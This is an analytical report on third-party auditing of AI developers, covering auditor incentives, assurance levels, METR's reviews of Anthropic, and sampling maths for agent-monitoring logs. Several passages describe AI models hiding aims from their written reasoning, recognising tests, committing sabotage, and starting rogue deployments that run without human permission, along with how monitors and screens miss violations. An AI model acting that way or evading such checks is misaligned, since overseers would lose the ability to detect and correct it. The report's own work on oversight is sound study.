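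Other evidence is mixed. The board finalised 28 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025 before its chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). But its inspectors still faulted a third of the audits at Grant Thornton and BDO, and 66% of the brokerage-firm audits they inspected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). The inspectors are clearly still finding problems, though Kramer mainly suspects leniency towards the largest and most influential firms. Outside the United States there was no similar improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that findings rose slightly in 2025 in a worldwide survey of audit regulators.

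A low deficiency rate may only mean that the inspectors missed problems, just as a clean audit report may only mean that the auditor did. Adding another layer of inspectors would raise the same doubt about them. Publishing the results helps because it at least lets outsiders like Kramer notice odd numbers.

The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again, while PCAOB inspectors mostly examine what the auditor did and recorded. A well-made file can contain an invented reading, and only a second measurement would expose it. A supervisor of AI auditors could use both methods. It could rerun a sample of the auditor's tests on the same version of a model, but to check the auditor's judgement about whether a company had held a safety review, it would have to re-examine the evidence.

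### Paying auditors for what they catch

*Both eyes open* (Bova and co-authors, 2024) models an AI audit market in which paying auditors a reward for each violation they find completely fails to offset their incentive to please the client.

In the model, every AI company must have an auditor. The auditor decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company but loses 1 unit of money, because good audits cost more than companies will pay. A low-quality auditor breaks even and never catches an unsafe company. The companies can tell which kind of auditor they have before they decide whether to skimp on safety. The government can't tell, but it wants high-quality audits and is willing to pay 1.2 units per company audited.

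The interesting case is a company that behaves safely only if it has a high-quality auditor. The table shows what each kind of auditor earns in that case.

| Government payment | High-quality auditor | Low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2 for every audit | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| 1.2, withdrawn if the auditor missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

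Rewarding an auditor for catching violators fails because a high-quality auditor deters the violations it would be paid to catch. With nothing to find, it earns nothing and stops investing in audit quality, and the companies go back to committing violations. A larger reward doesn't help, because a high-quality auditor would still have nobody to catch.

Bova and co-authors prefer the last scheme in the table, which they call "vigilant incentives". The high-quality auditor keeps its payment because its company behaved, while the low-quality auditor loses its payment for failing to notice its company cutting corners. This makes investing in quality the better choice by 0.2 units.

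They then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy whichever of their peers are earning more. They focused on situations where society is better off if companies are safe, but companies gain by being unsafe. Under the reward for catching violators, virtually all auditors ended up low-quality and companies stayed unsafe. Under vigilant incentives, many but not all auditors were high-quality. If every company behaves safely whoever audits it, a low-quality auditor has no violations to miss and keeps the full 1.2, so more auditors become low-quality until some companies become unsafe again.

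The scheme is also slow to improve a market where companies cut corners no matter who audits them. Companies compete in pairs and the auditor has to catch both, so even a high-quality auditor usually misses something and loses the payment. In the model, the payment would have to be about 2.8 (1 / 0.6²) instead of 1.2 to make high quality worthwhile for the auditor. Payments that large would keep auditors strict even where the risks are low, which would slow down useful products for little benefit.

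All of these numbers are assumptions, and the model leaves out important problems, such as auditors taking bribes or wrongly accusing safe companies. In reality, auditors who lose money only for missing violations might flag anything doubtful to protect themselves. Much of the result also depends on assuming that companies can judge auditors better than the government can, which is plausible for AI developers.

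The most demanding assumption is that the government eventually learns about every violation the auditor missed. If it learns about only some of them, low-quality auditors keep part of their expected payment. High quality is then profitable for auditors only if the chance of discovery is above 1 divided by the payment, or 83% for a payment of 1.2. With a payment of 5, a 20% chance would be enough, but the government would be spending four times as much. Since nobody may notice for years that an AI company skipped a safety test, a scheme like this would probably need its own programme of re-checks.

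Gujarat's accuracy bonus for auditors was closer to vigilant incentives than to a reward for finding violations, because an auditor could earn the top rate by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

### Public and private auditors

A government could avoid the conflict of interest by auditing companies itself, as the EU's AI Office can. Public auditors have no client to lose and can often demand evidence that a contractor would have to negotiate for. But the AI Office's evaluation unit is small, and governments struggle to match what AI companies pay for the same skills.

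Public inspectors can also do a poor job. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because it thought inspections by the regulator, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, had failed. A public body also answers to politicians, who can replace its leaders or cut its budget, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. Bova and co-authors compared private auditors under vigilant incentives with a government that regulates companies directly. When nobody knew how risky a technology was, the private auditors did much better at reducing danger without holding back harmless products. But their scheme needs a government that can notice what the auditors miss.

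Public and private roles in auditing can be combined. In the reformed Gujarat system, private firms took the measurements, while a public scheme decided which sites they audited, what they were paid and who checked their work. That division seems sensible for AI as well, because it uses private expertise without letting the audited company control the auditor.

Copying the Gujarat scheme exactly would be difficult. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps not many more firms able to audit them. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems, and random reassignment every year would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for complex work such as financial auditing. For example, a public body could appoint a developer's auditor for four years and bar the developer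 from dismissing it during that time. The auditor would then have time to learn the developer's systems and little reason to please the developer.

### New laws on AI auditors

American states have started to regulate AI auditors, but they have mostly left the choice of auditor to the developer. The Illinois act requires developers to hire their own. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on who may audit AI systems (StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026)).

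The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an applicant manages conflicts of interest and operates free of the assessed company's control. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, which may charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending the organisations, for example over misleading audit reports.

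An early draft of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to buy an audit. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise (CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026)). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. Developers therefore have less reason to buy an audit, but they also gain less from a lenient one. That is probably a good tradeoff while nobody knows how reliable the auditors are.

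The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bans anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, analysing an earlier version, said the aim was to identify reliable auditors in case a later law requires audits. Industry associations opposed that version. A June 2026 draft on CalMatters barred auditors from negotiating for a job with the organisation they were auditing, and from auditing companies in which they had a compromising financial interest. It also protected whistleblowers at audit firms and let the state remove auditors who broke the rules from the register.

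Virginia's HB 797 goes less far, directing a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could take up in early 2027.

These measures should keep out unqualified auditors and the most obvious conflicts of interest. But they closely resemble the safeguards that Gujarat had before its reform, when auditors also needed qualifications and state certificates, and could lose them for false reports. Even with SB 813's ban on paying for results, an auditor that hopes to work for the same developer next year has a stake in the result. The law doesn't require the agency to re-check any audits. The agency could add re-checks when it writes the detailed procedures, and the Gujarat results suggest that it should.

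The White House accord has even less on this subject. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, complains that it calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO: the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*). Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour, and one might even hire the firm that helped design its safety controls. The minimum standards due in January don't obviously solve this problem, because they apply to the companies' internal controls, not to the auditors.

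Desai has a commercial interest, since Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms over, say, small research groups. Her criticism is still reasonable. Her interest matters more for her proposed remedies, which are minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of quality. The reviews could work like PCAOB inspections and might do a lot of good. But none of her remedies would stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, an arrangement that firms like Schellman presumably have little wish to end.

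## Gaining access to a company's evidence and judging its practices

Anthropic wrote in a public report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, the company put the most likely figure just below 2 but said it might plausibly be higher than 2, as Brinsa reported in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Outsiders know this only because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got to read the private version. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

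An auditor with only the public version could have checked every step of the argument and still ended up more confident than Anthropic was. Even an independent auditor needs access to the company's evidence to avoid this, and outside the EU the companies mostly decide how much access to give.

### Kinds of access

Testers usually classify access by how much of a model they can see. With black-box access, they send the model inputs and see only its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines white-box access as access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), architecture, training data and development documents. Most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the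 end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues.

An auditor of the company also needs evidence about people and decisions.

| Evidence | What an auditor can conclude from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | Whether the model broke a rule in these tests | What it does in situations nobody tested |
| The model's written reasoning | Sometimes why it acted, or whether it suspected a test | Whether it left anything out |
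| Weights and internal activity | Whether customers get the model that the auditor tested; signs of aims that the model doesn't state | What those signs mean, since the methods are young |
| Training data and logs | What the developer rewarded the model for | How the model will behave as a result |
| Internal documents | What managers knew and decided, and when | Whether staff did what the documents describe |
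| Staff | How people make decisions in practice | Whether they are candid, or know the whole story |

The most intrusive access isn't always the most useful. A model's weights don't show whether a safety officer approved the model before employees used it. An auditor can determine that from an approval form and a server log, which would be of little use to a thief.

An auditor needs deeper access to investigate what a model might be hiding. Before relying on the model's written reasoning, the auditor has to know how the developer trained that reasoning, because penalising a model for writing about forbidden plans may only teach it to stop writing about them. Training data can also reveal a lot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found it unsurprising that auditors had caught biases planted in a model, especially when they could search the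 training data.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four common ways to make one:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while employees use an internal version with wider permissions.
- The company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
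- Each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't.
- The company protects its public service well and its stored weights badly.

To show how many such errors an audit has ruled out, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Access | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, and its reasoning; a few internal documents; some key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
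| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; unredacted safety documents; records of decisions and incidents; some training data; interviews across departments | Negligence; policies that staff don't follow; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
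| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident hardware records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

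The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that nobody is actively lying. At AAL-3 the remaining assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant to be reliable even when a rich and determined party tries to cheat, and might one day be used to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

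Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year, and that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The levels that exist today, or nearly exist, are therefore the least effective against a company that is hiding something.

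Their cost estimates are very rough: $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $5 million is 1%, so cost is probably a smaller obstacle than finding enough qualified auditors and persuading companies to let them in. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

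The last two columns of the table are expert judgements, not detection rates that anyone has measured with planted violations.

### Security and trade secrets

Companies have a real security reason to restrict auditors' access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Every auditor adds people, laptops and login details that an attacker could target.

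Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, including some from AI developers and evaluation organisations, and listed seven risks of outside access. Somebody could steal the model, reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it or get round its safety measures. Confidential information could leak by accident, an attacker could steal an evaluator's credentials, or the access could continue after the evaluation ended. The group matched each risk to six kinds of access and proposed suitable security controls, such as giving evaluators only the access they need, and only for a limited time. Google supported the project, but the group didn't conclude that companies should keep evaluators out.

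A company can also show an auditor evidence without handing it over. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also analyse material too sensitive to share and give the auditor only a summary, although the auditor would then have to check the system's work.

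Anthropic has gone further, announcing on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, as 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). If auditors work on the company's own machines, the weights don't have to be copied elsewhere. The security objection is therefore a good reason to control how auditors use the weights, but not to withhold the minutes of a safety meeting.

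Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because an auditor who has seen one still can't disclose it. People outside the company then have to trust the auditor's judgement of evidence they can't see. A company that decides for itself what is confidential can also hide embarrassing facts by calling them trade secrets.

One remedy is to let more people read the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the unredacted version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The Illinois act only requires developers to send the state the redacted copy. The auditor can also judge the redactions publicly, as Anthropic asked METR to do in 2025. METR reported what kind of information the company had removed, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with transparency, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with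 the company. It found the redactions small and reasonable.

### Auditing one safeguard from start to finish

Suppose an AI company's policy requires software to scan every session in which an AI agent works inside the company, and requires an employee to review every alert within 24 hours. An auditor has to judge whether the company followed this policy from January to June.

The auditor starts by listing the company's claims. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes this fairly easy by dividing its argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that nobody intended) into eight numbered claims. Some are too broad to test directly, such as the claim that Anthropic's threat modelling is "sufficient", so the auditor has to break them into statements that a record could contradict. The monitoring policy contains two such statements: that the software scanned every session, and that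 somebody reviewed every alert in time.

Next the auditor requests evidence, including the monitoring log, the alert log, the staff rota and a list of every system on which agents run. The company might have forgotten to list a system, so the auditor also asks for records kept for other purposes, such as bills for computing power.

It is useful for auditors to write down their assumptions and ask the company to confirm or deny each one. METR did this in 2025 with an "assurance checklist" it sent to Anthropic. One item was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. Gathering evidence for an outsider can also turn up problems. While assembling transcripts for METR in August 2026, Anthropic found problems that its own search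 for security incidents had missed (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

The auditor then checks that the safeguard exists. An engineer runs a harmless session designed to set off an alert, the alert appears, and an employee reviews it an hour later. This shows only that the monitoring worked that day, when everyone knew the auditor was there.

To test whether the monitoring software worked for the whole six months, the auditor compares its log with the bills. The bills show 1,000,000 agent sessions, but the log shows only 950,000. The 50,000 missing sessions all ran on a group of computers that a research team began using in May and that nobody connected to the software. The software raised 400 alerts, and according to the alert log, staff reviewed 380 of them (95%) within 24 hours.

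In separate interviews, two reviewers then tell the auditor that they closed alerts in batches without reading them during a busy product launch in April. The auditor goes back to the alert log and finds 60 alerts that were closed within the same two minutes. If nobody read those, staff properly reviewed only 320 alerts on time, or 80%.

The value of interviews depends partly on who chooses the interviewees. METR wanted to question Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its checklist. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and also let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account didn't substantially contradict the company's answers. But one interview is weak evidence, and an employee with something awkward to say may not volunteer.

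Finally, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company replies that the 60 alerts were duplicates caused by a faulty rule, so reading one was enough. The auditor checks and confirms this for 45 of them. The figure for timely reviews rises to 365 out of 400, or 91%, and the auditor records the original figure, the company's objection and the correction in the report. The auditor concludes that the company left 50,000 sessions unscanned, reviewed 20 alerts late and left 15 unread when it closed them.

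If the company wants to remove the research team's name, the auditor notes the removal and that it doesn't affect the finding. If the company wants to remove the number 50,000, the auditor should object, and record the objection in the report if the company insists.

### METR's reviews

METR has done more of this kind of work on frontier developers than most organisations. It has mostly judged whether a company's evidence supports its claims about risk. This differs somewhat from checking compliance with a rule, but the access problems are the same.

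METR's October 2025 review covered Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 committing sabotage, meaning misaligned actions of their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits. A small METR team read the unredacted argument, a critical review by another Anthropic team and samples of test data, then asked follow-up questions over about two months.

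METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its final review listed nine minor and three significant issues, none serious enough to change the conclusion. An earlier version had listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the numbers fell mostly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime.

Two of the significant issues were about what a model can do without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might learn in training to conceal its aims or recognise a test almost by instinct, leaving no sign in its reasoning. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models. METR still agreed with the conclusion, in part because Opus 4 wasn't very capable, which is a good reason but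 a weaker one for each new, more capable model.

METR obtained the most useful piece of withheld evidence by asking a follow-up question. Anthropic had first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that the first answer was dishonest, but Anthropic hadn't looked hard enough until an outsider asked.

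Other withheld information made METR more confident. Anthropic shared estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which helped rule out a dramatic jump in ability. METR couldn't verify those estimates directly.

METR became more critical in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. Its main concern was that the model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. The review found that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion, which doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the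 public version in response.

### The pilot with four companies

When an auditor reviews a company's own report, the company chooses the questions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR instead set the starting question itself and used the same one for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission.

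Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how employees used and monitored AI. METR also ran its own tests. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information about themselves, and METR pointed out redactions only where it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing how the assessment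 was going.

METR was unusually frank about the compromises it made to keep the good relationships it needs with the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Each decision sounds reasonable, but together they probably made the report more favorable to the companies than it would have been if METR could have demanded the evidence.

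### Agreement without the evidence

METR published three more documents about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The first was Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers saw only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, mainly because its models still had limited capabilities, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the material a company redacts would reassure them.

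The other two came out on 5 November, after a much deeper investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The investigation was close to AAL-2 in access and duration, but it covered only one topic. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

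In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Because these figures vary so much, readers would want to see what else persuaded METR. They mostly can't, because the report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers.

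This reason is plausible, since rivals would want to know exactly how AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. METR was also free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different number from the same material, and the public can't find out whether they would have. A second auditor or a regulator with access to the full evidence could at least check METR's interpretation.

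In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the companion document on the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An auditor who saw only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

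### Whether METR is independent enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges rejects this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has only the authority that Anthropic allows it, which Anthropic can revoke. Some METR employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

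The charge of dependence is only partly convincing. METR discloses these ties itself, and in 2026 it repeatedly told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. According to 春夏冬, under the October arrangement Anthropic also has no veto over METR's publication of its risk analysis. Still, METR's staff will presumably grow more sympathetic to the people they are judging because they share an office and tools with them.

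Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. A bank can't end its supervisor's examination because it dislikes a question, but Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement. METR could then tell the public that it had lost access, but it couldn't force Anthropic to hand over the evidence.

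## Choosing which records to inspect, and how many

Even an auditor with access to every record can't read them all. The company in the monitoring example ran 1,000,000 agent sessions in six months. At five minutes per transcript, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 40 years to read them. The auditor therefore has to read a sample or use software to screen the records first, and can miss violations either way.

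### The chance of finding a violation

Suppose the auditor picks transcripts at random. Let r be the share of transcripts that contain a violation, and d the detection rate, here the chance that the auditor notices the violation in a transcript that has one. A randomly picked transcript leads to a finding with probability r × d, because it has to contain a violation and the auditor has to notice it. The chance of finding nothing in that transcript is 1 − r × d. To find nothing in n transcripts, the auditor has to find nothing n times in a row, so:

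chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ

If 1% of transcripts contain a violation and the auditor notices 80% of those, reading 100 transcripts gives a 55% chance of finding at least one, and reading 300 gives 91%. If only 1 in 10,000 transcripts contains a violation, reading 300 gives a 2.4% chance.

Because r and d are multiplied together, an auditor who notices 40% of violations instead of 80% has to read about twice as many transcripts to have the same chance of finding one. The total number of transcripts hardly matters unless the auditor reads a large share of them. A random sample of 300 transcripts from 10 million is about as informative as a random sample of 300 from 10,000.

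The formula requires the auditor to draw each transcript separately. Reading 50 transcripts from each of 20 tasks is usually less informative than reading 1,000 separately drawn transcripts, because a model that breaks a rule on one task may well break it every time it gets that task.

### What it means to find nothing

An auditor who reads 300 random transcripts and finds no violations can't conclude that there are none, even if the auditor never overlooks one. If the true rate were 0.5%, a sample of 300 would contain no violations 22% of the time, so the sample doesn't rule out that rate. If the true rate were 2%, this would happen only 0.2% of the time.

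By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would occur 5% of the time. With a perfect detector, that is the r for which (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r. So n × r ≈ 3, and the upper limit is:

r ≈ 3/n

If an auditor checks n randomly chosen transcripts and finds no violations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the violation rate, with 95% confidence. For 300 clean transcripts, the limit is 1%. If the auditor catches only a share d of violations, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same reasoning to plan reviews of tests for AI agents. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, it recommends about 75 clean transcripts if humans read them and catch 80%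 of violations, or about 120 if software reads them and catches half.

The required sample grows quickly as the rate gets smaller.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean transcripts needed, perfect detector | Clean transcripts needed, half of violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 120 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Auditors who report on many rules at once need even larger samples. If an auditor gives ten separate upper limits, each with a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can reach about 40%. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the 5% among the ten results. Each limit then becomes about 5.3/n, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes 530 transcripts instead of 300, a fairly small increase for ten times as many conclusions.

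If an auditor found no violations in 3,000 transcripts from the company with a million sessions, there could still be 1,000 violations in total. That may be acceptable if the violations are emails sent too early, but not if they are break-ins. The auditor would have to read about 300,000 transcripts to rule out more than ten violations.

### Rare violations and false positives

Software can read all million transcripts, but it will also flag some without a violation. Suppose 100 transcripts contain a violation, and a screening program catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging only 1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 90 transcripts and wrongly flag about 10,000 of the other 999,900, so more than 99% of its flags would be wrong.

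Reviewers would need about 840 hours to read the flagged transcripts at five minutes each, and they might get used to dismissing flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

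A second, more careful screen helps a lot. It might be a stronger AI model that reads the whole transcript along with the rules. Since it reads only about 10,000 transcripts, it can cost 100 times as much per transcript as the first screen for roughly the same total. The table assumes that it also catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sessions.

| | Sessions with a violation | Innocent sessions | Share with a violation |
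|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the cheap screen | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both screens | 81 | 100 | 45% |

People now have to read 181 transcripts, which takes about 15 hours. But the combined detection rate falls to 81%, because each screen misses some violations.

The auditor can recover most of this loss by making the first screen less strict. If the first screen catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of innocent sessions, the second screen will pass on 89 violations and 500 false positives, which take about 49 hours to read. This is usually worthwhile, because the second screen can remove false positives but can't recover violations that the first one discarded.

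These numbers apply when the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same innocent sessions, the second screen will remove few false positives. Overlap is less of a problem for missed violations. If both screens miss the same 10% of violations, the pair misses 10%, compared with 19% if their misses were unrelated.

To test the first screen, an auditor can read a random sample of the transcripts it discarded. But even if 3,000 sampled transcripts are all clean, the discarded pile could still contain almost 1,000 violations, so the sample can reveal a badly broken screen but can't show that a screen is good. Planting violations is a more efficient test. If the auditor plants 50 varied and realistic violations and the screen flags 45, the screen's detection rate is probably near 90%, at least for violations like those.

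### Random and targeted selection

Financial auditors often examine every very large transaction and sample the rest. In one common method, monetary unit sampling, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so a $100,000 invoice is 100 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. Auditors also look at unusual entries, such as large manual adjustments made just before the end of the year.

A transcript has no dollar value, so an auditor of AI needs other signs of risk. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at sessions with tool errors, sessions that nearly reached a length limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. It also suggests looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found an unintended shortcut. An auditor checking for unauthorised actions could add sessions in which the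 model used a password, spent money or deleted files.

Targeting high-risk sessions finds more violations, but it can badly distort the estimate of the overall violation rate. Suppose a company has 100,000 sessions. The auditor classes 5,000 of them as high-risk, and 2% of those (100) contain a violation. Of the other 95,000 sessions, 0.1% (95) contain one. The auditor has time to read 1,000 sessions and notices every violation in them.

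| Sessions read | Violations found, on average | Can the auditor estimate the company's total? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the whole list | 2 | Yes, roughly |
| 1,000 high-risk | 20 | No |
| 500 high-risk and 500 others | 10 or 11 | Yes, roughly |

An auditor who read only high-risk sessions and applied their 2% violation rate to all of the company's sessions would estimate 2,000 violations, about ten times the true number. An auditor who assumed the other sessions were clean would miss almost half of the violations.

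With mixed selection, the auditor can correct for the targeting by weighting the violations found. If the auditor reads 500 of the 5,000 high-risk sessions and 1 in 190 of the others, each violation counts as 10 in the first group and 190 in the second. The estimated total is typically off by about 140 violations, roughly the same as with a fully random sample. Neither estimate is precise when the true total is 195, but the mixed sample finds about five times as many violations to investigate and correct. The random half can also show the auditor that the list of warning signs is wrong, and it prevents anyone from avoiding all risk of inspection by learning the list.

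Anthropic reviewed one group of transcripts in full and sampled another after discovering that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with its models, from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an AI model screened everything people had written in those chats and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get a model to misbehave. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

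Reading everything without an innocent explanation and sampling the rest was sensible, but by the rule of three, a sample of 30 could only rule out misuse in more than about 10% of the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic also admitted that a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. There were only 378 red-teaming transcripts, so it would have been better to read them all.

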